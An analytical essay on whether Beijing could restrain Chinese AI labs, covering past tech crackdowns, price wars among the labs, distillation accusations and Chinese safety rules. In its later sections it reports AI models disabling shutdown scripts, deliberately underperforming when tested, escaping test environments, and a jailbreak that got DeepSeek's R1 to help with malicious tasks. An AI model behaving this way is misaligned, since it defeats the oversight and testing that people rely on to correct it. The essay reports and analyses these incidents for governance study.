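Ant Group's share sale is the clearest case of officials stopping something a company badly wanted. Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech on 24 October 2020, and officials halted the sale ten days later, after investors had already ordered their shares. Ant then spent more than two years restructuring under the central bank's supervision, and Ma gave up control of the company.

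Didi's case is closer to that of a lab that races despite a warning. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that the CAC had suggested Didi delay its New York listing and check its data security first. Didi listed anyway on 30 June 2021 and raised about $4.4 billion. The CAC announced an investigation two days later and ordered the app's removal two days after that. Didi left the New York exchange within a year. Other founders could see that ignoring informal advice might lead to consequences far worse than a fine.

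These cases confirm that the state can impose a very large penalty, but they are much weaker evidence about p, the chance that officials find out, because a share sale, a new game and a popular app are all public. Regulators already knew Ant's plans because Ant had asked for permission.

Regulators were slow to act when companies' misconduct was less visible. The CAC said that Didi's illegal handling of personal data had begun in June 2015, seven years before the fine. The market regulator dated Alibaba's illegal treatment of merchants to 2015 as well. Rivals had complained about it publicly for years, but the investigation took less than four months once it opened. Officials may have lacked the will rather than the information to act earlier, but either problem would also delay action against a dangerous training run.

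The market regulator's antitrust bureau had only about 40 staff when it fined Alibaba, according to Reuters. That was enough to build a case against one company, particularly with the leadership's backing and merchants ready to testify. Monitoring dozens of AI labs would mean tracking their chip purchases, reading their training records and understanding test results that change with every model. It would require engineers as well as lawyers, and they would have to work continuously, even when no scandal was in the news. China has regulators that do this kind of work for nuclear power and civil aviation, but they built their expertise over decades and inspect machines that change more slowly than AI models.

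Even the punishments allowed much activity to continue. People who already had Didi's app could still order cars after it was removed from app stores, and existing games stayed on sale during the licence freeze. An AI lab under similar measures might struggle to gain new users while its researchers continued their work.

The leadership began easing the crackdown while some of the cases were still open. In April 2022, with the economy weakening, the Politburo promised support for internet companies. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited entrepreneurs to a meeting in Beijing, which Ma and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek attended. By then the leadership had come to see private technology companies as allies in its competition with the United States, so another campaign against them would do more harm to its own interests than the last one.

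### What an order to slow AI might run into

Scholars of Chinese business disagree about how to explain such episodes, and their accounts lead to different expectations about an order to slow AI. Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai use the term "party-state capitalism". In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022) and other work, they argue that the leadership now puts the Party's political survival and national security ahead of growth. The Party has therefore spread its organisations and the state's money through private firms, so ownership is a less reliable guide than it used to be to whose interests a company serves.

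On this view, an order to slow AI would have a good chance of working if the leadership saw advanced AI as a threat to the Party. Founders would understand the political risk of refusing, and officials could repeat the message through committees, shareholders and funds. But a leadership that puts security first may instead want the most powerful models as soon as possible, and could order labs to speed up. The DeepSeek investments only partly fit this view, because the state invested large sums but the founder apparently kept control.

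Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) explains why regulation in China swings between neglect and severity. Agencies are reluctant to take on large companies that bring growth and have powerful friends, so they do little until the top leadership shows alarm. They then compete to prove their zeal, and their combined actions do more damage than the leaders intended. Share prices and investment fall, and the leaders signal that agencies should ease off. This happened on a small scale in the games industry in December 2023, when draft limits on players' spending caused Tencent's shares to fall 12% in a day. About a month later the draft disappeared from the regulator's website.

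Suppose, extending the earlier example, that the fine is 3 and that officials catch a racing lab with probability 0.9 during a campaign and 0.1 at other times. The expected fine is 2.7 during the campaign, well above the 1 that a lab gains by racing, so every lab holds back. Afterwards it falls to 0.3 and they all race again. If campaigns cover two years in every ten, the labs race for the other eight. This would not be lasting control, though a two-year pause could still be valuable if researchers used it to make models safer.

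Zhang has also applied the argument to AI. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes the existing rules as signalling support for the industry while giving the public little protection. Zhang warns that this leniency could delay regulation until there is an accident or even a disaster. If Zhang is right, a crackdown would probably come, but only after the harm that restraint is meant to prevent.

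China's Covid controls show that not every campaign fades quickly. For nearly three years, officials tested, tracked and confined people at enormous economic cost, because the leadership insisted and local officials could lose their jobs over an outbreak. But those officials had a cheap test that revealed most infections within days. No such test exists for a forbidden training run, so Beijing would find it much harder to judge whether a city was enforcing a ban.

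The cities are central to an older account, "fragmented authoritarianism". Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed it in *Policy Making in China* (1988) from a study of energy projects. They found that authority below the top leaders was divided among ministries and provinces with their own budgets and goals. A ministry could not give binding orders to a province of the same rank, so they had to bargain. Decisions stalled, or changed as they passed from one office to the next.

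The chip documents fit this pattern. Beijing wanted state-backed data centres to use Chinese processors, while local ventures planned around the chips that would attract customers. An order to slow AI would create a sharper conflict. Hangzhou benefits from DeepSeek's taxes, jobs and reputation, and would bear much of the loss if the company stopped growing, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster would be spread over the whole country and beyond. City officials would have good reason to classify a large training run as routine, help a lab find an exemption or avoid asking about it.

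Companies also have commercial reasons to push in the same direction. In *Red Open Source*, Tomek (2025) compared DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen and concluded that the Party influences both through subsidies, state shareholdings and compulsory filing, but that intense market competition drives them just as much.

The three accounts overlap, and each fits part of the record. Zhang's seems to best describe the first months after an order, when agencies would rush to enforce it and the main labs would probably stop any work that officials could see. Fragmented authoritarianism is more useful for the years that follow, when enforcement would depend on offices that benefit from growth. For the order to last, the leadership would have to treat it as a matter of the Party's survival, as Pearson and colleagues' account allows. It would also have to judge local officials by whether they found hidden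 training runs, and have inspectors who could find them.

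## Commercial competition among Chinese labs

Since 2024, Chinese AI labs have undercut each other's prices, hired each other's researchers and released similar models within days of each other. They have behaved as though Beijing were not managing the competition. If it were, it would probably divide the work among the labs, stop them from selling at a loss and decide which of them should build the largest models.

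### Cheap tokens and free bubble tea

DeepSeek began the price war on 6 May 2024, when it was still little known. It charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens of input to its new V2 model and 2 yuan per million tokens of output. Nine days later ByteDance priced input to its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan. On 21 May Alibaba cut the input price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and within hours Baidu made two of its smaller models free.

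That July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business site 36Kr that the company had not meant to start a price war. He said it had set its price by adding a small margin to its costs. He had not expected larger companies, whose costs were higher, to match the price at a loss, and he compared their response to the subsidies internet companies once used to attract users.

Prices for the best models have since risen. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 when it released the model on 16 July 2026. Z.ai was charging $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek $0.87 for V4, while the American company Anthropic charged $50 for Fable. K3 cost about 17 times as much as V4, and V4 about three times as much as V2 had. A lab can charge a good price for one of the strongest models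 but has to sell at close to cost if it falls slightly behind, which gives it a reason to hurry even if no official ever mentions the United States.

The contest for ordinary users has been expensive too. Before the Lunar New Year holiday of February 2026, Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan to promote its Qwen chatbot, Tencent 1 billion for Yuanbao and Baidu 500 million for ERNIE. Much of this went on cash gifts and vouchers, including free bubble tea ordered through Qwen. A central planner would have had little reason to pay the same people to try three similar chatbots, but Alibaba and Tencent were both trying to catch up with ByteDance's Doubao, and people who get used to one assistant may not switch later.

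### Investors and staff

Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed a day later. Z.ai raised about HK$4.35 billion, or roughly 3.9 billion yuan, which is less than the three holiday budgets combined. MiniMax raised about HK$4.8 billion, and its shares doubled on the first day. Neither company was close to making a profit. In the first half of 2025 Z.ai lost 2.4 billion yuan, more than 12 times its revenue of 191 million. A company with losses like these has to keep persuading investors that its next model will be better.

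Moonshot is still private but faces similar pressure. In May 2026 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion, about a hundred times its annual recurring revenue of a little over $200 million. Its investors would not welcome a six-month pause for safety tests, particularly if Z.ai released a model in the meantime.

Some of the investors are competitors. Besides Alibaba, Moonshot's backers include Tencent and Meituan, according to Gordon. Tencent is also one of 31 new investors in DeepSeek's second funding round, along with the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek holt 31 neue Geldgeber in die zweite Finanzierungsrunde* (Dobler 2026). So far, shared owners have mostly financed more competition. In principle, they could ask several labs to slow down together, and a government that wanted to approach the industry privately could start with Tencent.

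The labs also compete for staff. Zhou Chang, who had led work on Qwen, left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024. Alibaba reportedly began arbitration over a non-compete agreement, which it would have had little reason to do if both companies were part of a single national project. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek-V2, moved to Xiaomi to lead work on its MiMo models. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and made Yao its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

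### A new model every few months

The table lists the main releases of four labs from December 2024 onwards. It leaves out smaller updates, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have released newer models than those listed.

| Lab | Main releases |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025), V3.1 (August 2025), V3.2 (December 2025) |
| Moonshot | K1.5 (January 2025), K2 (July 2025), K2 Thinking (November 2025), K2.5 (January 2026), K3 (July 2026) |
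| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025), Qwen3 (April 2025), Qwen3-Max (September 2025), Qwen3.5 (February 2026) |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-4.6 (September 2025), GLM-4.7 (December 2025), GLM-5 (February 2026) |

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba each averaged about four months between the releases in the table, and Z.ai averaged a little over two. Some release dates look chosen in direct response to competitors. Moonshot released K1.5 on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max nine days later, on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most people in China were on holiday.

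After R1, DeepSeek released only updates to its existing models until August 2025. This slow pace was probably due partly to trouble with Huawei's chips, so official guidance to use them may have held the company back while pressure from other labs pushed it to hurry.

### What Liang Wenfeng wants

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund rather than a state project, and chasing users has not been its priority. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made money with High-Flyer, a Hangzhou fund that used machine learning to trade shares. By 2021, before the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 chips to China, High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of them. In 2023 it announced a separate laboratory for artificial general intelligence, which became DeepSeek.

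In the 36Kr interview, Liang said that DeepSeek's goal was general intelligence and that winning users was not the main purpose. Liang expected general intelligence within a lifetime, perhaps in two years or ten, and said the obstacle was American limits on chips, not money. Liang also wanted Chinese companies to do original research after decades of building on other people's inventions.

Patriotism at a lab does not imply state direction, since an engineer can want China to lead in AI without any official having asked for it. There is no sign that officials chose DeepSeek in advance. The company had already built R1 when Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting on the day of its release, and Xi invited him to another a month later.

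A founder with this aim may be harder to slow down than an ordinary businessman. A government could compensate a company that wants profits, which would reduce c, the cost of obeying in the earlier example. Money would have less influence on someone who believes that general intelligence is within reach and wants to build it.

### Counting the filings

Launch approvals leave a public record of who is making what. In *China's AI Landscape*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian uses more than 6,000 of these records, up to November 2025, to argue that the field is "a free-for-all, not a central plan".

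Private companies have dominated model development and deployment since 2023. Among state-owned firms, the computing group Inspur had seven models on the list, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Public hospitals and state-controlled banks mostly used AI for narrow jobs such as answering customers' questions. Among private firms, Alibaba concentrated on retail and Tencent on entertainment. Qian concludes that labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which concentrate on large general-purpose text models and whose founders talk about general intelligence, are in the minority.

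The records also show that new deployments surged about three months after DeepSeek released R1, and newly developed models about six months after. Since approval takes a few months, this timing fits reports that companies hurried to use DeepSeek's model or develop their own in response.

An earlier count also suggests a crowded field. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found 3,739 registered generative tools in April 2025, from roughly 2,000 companies. State-affiliated organisations had registered only about 22% of them, even counting any company in which a state fund held shares alongside private owners. 971 of the tools had "large model" in their records. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had complained in 2023 that China needed a million applications, not 100 large models.

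Local governments helped produce this crowded field. Five provinces and cities account for more than 80% of the models, and their districts bid against each other for AI companies. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its top reward for a filed model from 2 million yuan to 5 million between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offered 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens.

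These sums probably matter little to the leading labs. Z.ai spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, so Xuhui's 5 million would have covered 0.2% of that. Hangzhou's threshold is also very low. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly 1,500 times as many tokens. The subsidies do more to explain why China has so many models than why its best labs are moving so fast.

The registry has large gaps, as Qian acknowledges. It misses most of the race of 2025 because updates rarely get a new entry, and it leaves out military work, internal models and services abroad. It also counts a chatbot for civil engineers and a leading general model as one entry each. Alibaba had 66 entries in the Trivium count and DeepSeek had three.

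More seriously, ownership data can't show who gives a lab its instructions. If an official phoned a private lab and asked it to build a larger model, the registry would still list the model as private. Qian suspects that the state may have coordinated a wave of new developers in mid-2023. The data are good evidence against a plan in which the state builds the models itself or gives each company a separate task, but they are much weaker evidence about state influence over the handful of labs that matter most for safety.

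### Official complaints about wasteful competition

Chinese officials dislike some of this competition. They call it *neijuan*, or involution, which means everyone works harder or cuts prices and nobody gains. In July 2025 Xi asked local leaders whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The next month an official at the planning agency NDRC said the government would prevent disorderly competition in AI. In February 2026, during the holiday giveaways, the market regulator summoned Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and other platform companies and told them to avoid involution.

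These complaints suggest that the leadership was not managing the contest closely. They also had little visible effect on the number of models, since new filings kept rising in 2026.

They also weren't a form of restraint, because officials were worried about waste and falling profits rather than dangerous models. A successful campaign could still make restraint easier later. If weaker labs closed or merged, officials could spend more time watching each remaining company. But the survivors would probably be richer, and each could afford a larger training run.

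### The distillation accusations

The race may also have led labs to take serious legal risks. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil its model, Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made a similar accusation in April.

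The dispute grew much sharper when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling leading American models to build Kimi K3. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), translated by CSET, calls the accusations baseless and says that Chinese models had followed American ones after very short intervals. The spokesperson added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and promised to defend China's interests.

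In a joint advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA described distillation as the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. Moonshot had allegedly used 18 American models to train K2 and K3. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies believed that China's leaders tacitly encouraged distillation but did not direct it.

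Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States the next day to stop making unfounded accusations and attributed China's progress to its own efforts. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

A day later, Anthropic published a much more detailed account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which accuses seven Chinese labs and gives figures for five.

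| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to collect users' prompts and the models' replies.

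Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has an interest in making them look dependent on its work, but it is well placed to know how much traffic reached its servers. Linking fraudulent accounts to a particular company is harder, and outsiders can't check most of that evidence. US agencies reached similar conclusions, though they may have relied partly on what American companies told them. The general charge of large-scale distillation is credible, but the figures for each lab depend on Anthropic's methods.

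Anthropic alleges that during one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and showed people the answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with some people who used its models through outside coding tools. Both labs kept exchanges to train their own models.

Some of those customers worked for the Chinese state. One, who Anthropic thought probably had links to the army, submitted data from hundreds of security cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites, to find out whether a particular person was behaving unusually. Engineers building a case-management system for a city's police used DeepSeek, and their requests also went to Claude. If the account is accurate, two of China's best-known labs were sending police and military material to an American company.

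### The regulator steps in

The CAC reacted quickly. On 22 September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the regulator was investigating both companies. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) reports that it had first summoned all seven labs that Anthropic named. Sputnik's *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of Western reports, adds that CAC staff visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was.

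Neither company had commented publicly, and the CAC had not decided on a penalty. No penalty appears to have become public since. The investigation didn't stop DeepSeek from raising money and registering an export in October.

The CAC concentrated on the two labs that had allegedly passed on sensitive data, even though Alibaba's distillation campaign made up about 80% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. This suggests that officials objected to the sharing of sensitive data rather than to distillation itself.

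### Did officials know?

Chinese officials must at least have known about the distillation accusations, because Anthropic had made them publicly in February and the Commerce Ministry was defending the companies by July. There is no report of any Chinese office telling a lab to stop. This looks like tolerance, which made sense for a government that wanted strong models and was short of chips. It also fits the American agencies' view that Beijing encouraged distillation without directing it. That view is somewhat credible because the agencies had strong reason to blame Beijing for as much as they could.

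The relaying of customers' data is different because the CAC probably did not know about it until Anthropic published its report. Beijing had punished Didi severely for mishandling data and had reviewed Nvidia's chips for security risks, so it is hard to believe that the CAC would knowingly let police files go to San Francisco. The CAC opened its investigation within 12 days of the report.

The published accounts don't rule out a more suspicious reading. Some office may have known that labs were forwarding requests and done nothing because the labs' products were improving. The CAC would then have acted only when the matter became an embarrassment. Even on this reading, officials would not have known whose requests they were or what was in the data.

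Approval before launch would not have helped much, because an official who puts test questions to Kimi sees only the answers, and good answers from Claude and Kimi look much alike.

The episode gives a rare glimpse of p, the chance that officials find out what a lab is doing. Suppose that the state's own monitoring discovers a violation with probability s, and that if it fails, an outsider reveals the violation with probability t. Then

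p = s + (1 − s)t.

If s is 0.1 and t is 0.5, p is 0.55. With the earlier fine of 3, the expected fine is 1.65, which is enough to deter a lab that would gain 1 by racing. Without the outsider, p falls to 0.1 and the expected fine to 0.3, so the lab races. The values are invented, but in this example most of the deterrence seems to come from the outsider.

Anthropic could see the relayed requests because they arrived on its own servers, but no outsider would see a secret training run in the same way. This case suggests that p would be even lower for dangerous research, unless an employee or supplier reported it.

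The labs probably forwarded requests automatically, without checking which ones came from the police, so they may not have thought of themselves as defying the state. Being careless about a rule is a little different from disobeying an order. But even careless labs must have known that sending Chinese users' data to an American company could get them into serious trouble, and they apparently thought that better answers and better training data were worth the risk.

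If officials knew and ignored it, the problem would be the penalty (F) rather than the probability of detection (p), because detection does not deter a lab that expects no punishment. More inspectors would help only if officials had not known.

### Can the state direct a race without running it?

Those who believe Beijing directs the competition can accept nearly all of this and argue that the state pursues its goal by letting companies compete freely. It can announce that AI matters, let cities pay for it and leave the companies to compete, without setting prices or release dates. China's solar and electric-car industries grew in much the same way, with generous local support, brutal price wars and a few very strong survivors. Qian also describes the system as a hybrid of planning and markets.

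A standard economic model of contests shows how this could work. Suppose that n labs compete for a prize worth V, and that each lab's chance of winning equals its share of everything the labs spend. A lab that spends x while its rivals together spend y then chooses x to maximise

Vx/(x + y) − x.

If all the labs do this, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend

V(n − 1)/n.

With a prize of 12, two labs spend 6 in total and six labs spend 10. A government can therefore get more effort by subsidising new entrants or by making the prize bigger, for example with public contracts and adoption targets, without telling any lab what to do. Its leaders can complain about waste at the same time, since much of the extra spending goes on duplicate work.

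This reply is probably right about the many companies that build AI products for Chinese cities, hospitals and factories, but it is less convincing for the leading labs. DeepSeek had made general intelligence its aim by 2023, two years before the AI Plus plan. Much of the commercial reward also comes from abroad. The American coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build one of its models, and the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler work, according to Gordon.

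A race that the state encouraged could also continue without state support. If the state supplied 4 of the prize of 12 and then withdrew it, six labs would still spend about 6.7 in total competing for the remaining 8. To stop them, officials would have to penalise racing as well as stop rewarding it.

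## Chinese rules on dangerous AI and how far they bind labs

A government would need a binding rule before it could penalise labs for racing. Since 2024, Chinese officials have written a good deal about AI that could escape human control, help hackers or threaten human survival, but very little of it binds labs. Companies can legally ignore speeches and voluntary frameworks. Technical standards can matter more, because officials may refuse to approve a chatbot that fails them, but only laws and regulations carry their own penalties.

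| Date | Item | Kind | What a lab has to do | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0 | Voluntary framework | Nothing, though it gives advice on managing risks | No penalty |
| November 2025 | GB/T 45654, the standard for public chatbots | Recommended technical standard | Pass tests that mostly concern content | The launch may not get approval |
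| January 2026 | AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding law | Nothing new | No new penalty |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Policy guidance | Get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour | No known penalty of their own |
| July 2026 | Measures on humanlike AI services | Binding regulation | Watch users for signs of addiction and offer no virtual partners to children | Officials can issue warnings or suspend the service |
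| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | Speech | Nothing directly | No penalty |
| September 2026 | Article by State Security Minister Chen Yixin | Official article | Nothing directly | No penalty |

### Three versions of the safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework contains the most detailed official account of severe risks. TC260, a national standards committee, writes it under the guidance of the internet regulator, the CAC. In the first version, the drafters did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

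The 2025 document also adopted the principle of preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" because the goal was now to keep the technology under human control as well as to prevent risks, China Daily reported.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also covers things that existing models have reportedly done, such as changing or disabling a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately performing worse after detecting a test, and breaking out of a test environment into real computer systems. Its preface says that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should be vigilant about whether its speed and direction will exceed human control.

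Kevin Xu, who founded an American technology hedge fund, sees "more similarities than differences" between Chinese and American concerns about AI safety, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026).

But the same framework makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". On catastrophic risks, it promises to study guidelines that everyone could accept, which suggests that its drafters had not yet settled on any. It also calls on regulators to leave room for mistakes by letting new technology be tested in "sandboxes", or supervised trials.

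The framework could still influence later rules. Contributors to version 2.0 included influential technical bodies close to the government, as well as Alibaba and Huawei. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests their work may become a foundation for policy. For now, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding laws.

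Officials admit that testing is incomplete. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, quotes an expert describing a system of company self-assessments, outside checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre says China still needs regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. A regulator without regular guardrail tests is probably far from being able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

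In the earlier example with fines, a lab holds back when the expected fine pF is large enough. Ignoring a voluntary framework carries no penalty, so F is zero and pF is zero, even if officials know exactly what the lab is doing.

### What the leaders have said

Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". This was his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments. In January he had given the Politburo a similar warning about future technologies in general.

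The experts were unsure what Xi meant, because Chinese official language about security can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. They were also unsure whether the leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Xi did distinguish risks inherent in AI from secondary ones, which hints that they might be. In framework 3.0, the inherent risks include models that deceive their testers or refuse instructions, which are alignment problems.

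Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had different priorities in his September article. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen accused hostile forces of using generative AI to spread political rumours that threatened China's "political, institutional and ideological security". Chen also warned about AI-assisted hacking, foreign spying and Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products.

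Some of Chen's proposals could still affect labs. The minister wanted a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, and called for faster progress on laws covering the research, development and use of AI. A law on research could apply before there was a product to approve. But Chen also called for more work on chips and other basic technologies, and nothing in the article suggests labs should slow down.

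The strongest language came from a 16 November article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Matt Sheehan, whose map of Chinese AI agencies appears earlier, called it the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown either, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

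These statements may matter more than similar ones would in a country where ministers often disagree in public. Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese agencies do little about large companies until the top leadership shows alarm. An official who wants stricter rules for labs can now quote Xi and *Qiushi*, which was much harder two years ago. But other officials can quote the same leaders on the need for growth.

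### What the law requires

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its clause on AI commits the government to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, but does not change labs' duties. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, calls the clause mainly a policy signal.

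The CAC, the planning agency NDRC and the industry ministry MIIT issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. But they also promote agents, naming 19 settings where the agencies want people to use them.

In July, TC260 followed with more practical guidance, advising organisations that install agents to give an agent only the access it needs, keep it off outside networks and decide in advance which actions require a person's approval. This is sensible security advice, but it does not cover labs that train more powerful agents.

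When Chinese regulators want companies to comply, they set specific duties, as the measures on humanlike AI show. The measures, which the CAC released on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July, cover chatbots that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users. Companies must assess how dependent users have become, step in when someone shows signs of addiction or extreme emotion, and offer a special mode for minors. No Chinese regulation sets comparably specific duties for models that can copy themselves or resist being shut down.

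A general AI law could fill this gap, but progress has been slow. The State Council announced a few months after ChatGPT's release that it would work towards one, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). In May 2026 its annual plan called for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" but set no date. Caixin (财新网) reported the same intention on 4 November, and noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI. Two days later, lawmakers passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest lawsuits and Antarctic activities, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The only AI measure in that report was the ratification of the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization.

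China's legislature usually discusses a bill three times before passing it, so a general law is probably at least several months away. The law's supporters may also want different things from it. The State Council's plan describes a law for AI's "healthy development" and covers intellectual property, computing power and supply chains as well as security. Such a law could help labs get data and chips without limiting what they build.

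### What labs have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai), signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, a body linked to MIIT. Their promises included setting up safety teams, testing their models by attacking them and being more open about their safety work. Zhipu had already signed international commitments in Seoul that May. Signatories there agreed to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The Chinese commitments contain no such promise, and no one enforces either set.

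Two Chinese organisations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, went further in July 2025 when they published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable danger. Developers can release a green-zone model with routine monitoring, but a yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, they should suspend development, deployment or both. The framework therefore calls for full restraint, but a lab such as DeepSeek has no duty to follow it.

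The laboratory also tested leading Chinese and foreign models that month and placed none of them in the red zone:

- No model crossed the yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research.
- Most models were in the green zone for self-copying and for deception, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.
- Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.
- For biological and chemical weapons, the testers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

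Those models are now old. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported in an August headline that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise could reflect a change in method, because Concordia AI had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July. In May it had reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

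### How outsiders grade them

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that Max Tegmark co-founded, grades companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 used 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A panel of outside experts graded the companies on a scale where an A is worth 4 points.

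| Company | Country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | United States | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | China | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.98 |

The three Chinese companies scored about the same as xAI and Meta, so nationality alone doesn't explain the results. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. Companies also get credit on the index for publishing documents, so a lab that does careful work privately may get a worse grade than it deserves.

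Direct tests of a model avoid that problem. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked models to help with openly malicious tasks, using a common trick to bypass safeguards. A version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of the requests, while American models complied with 8%. The centre belongs to a rival government, but the gap is too large to be explained by small differences in method. According to AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated Chinese think tank similarly concluded that most coding models had too few safeguards against helping hackers.

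DeepSeek's R1 had also gone through a system that tests chatbots for political content. A lab can evidently satisfy the Chinese regulator and still release a model that helps with obviously criminal requests when someone uses a well-known trick.

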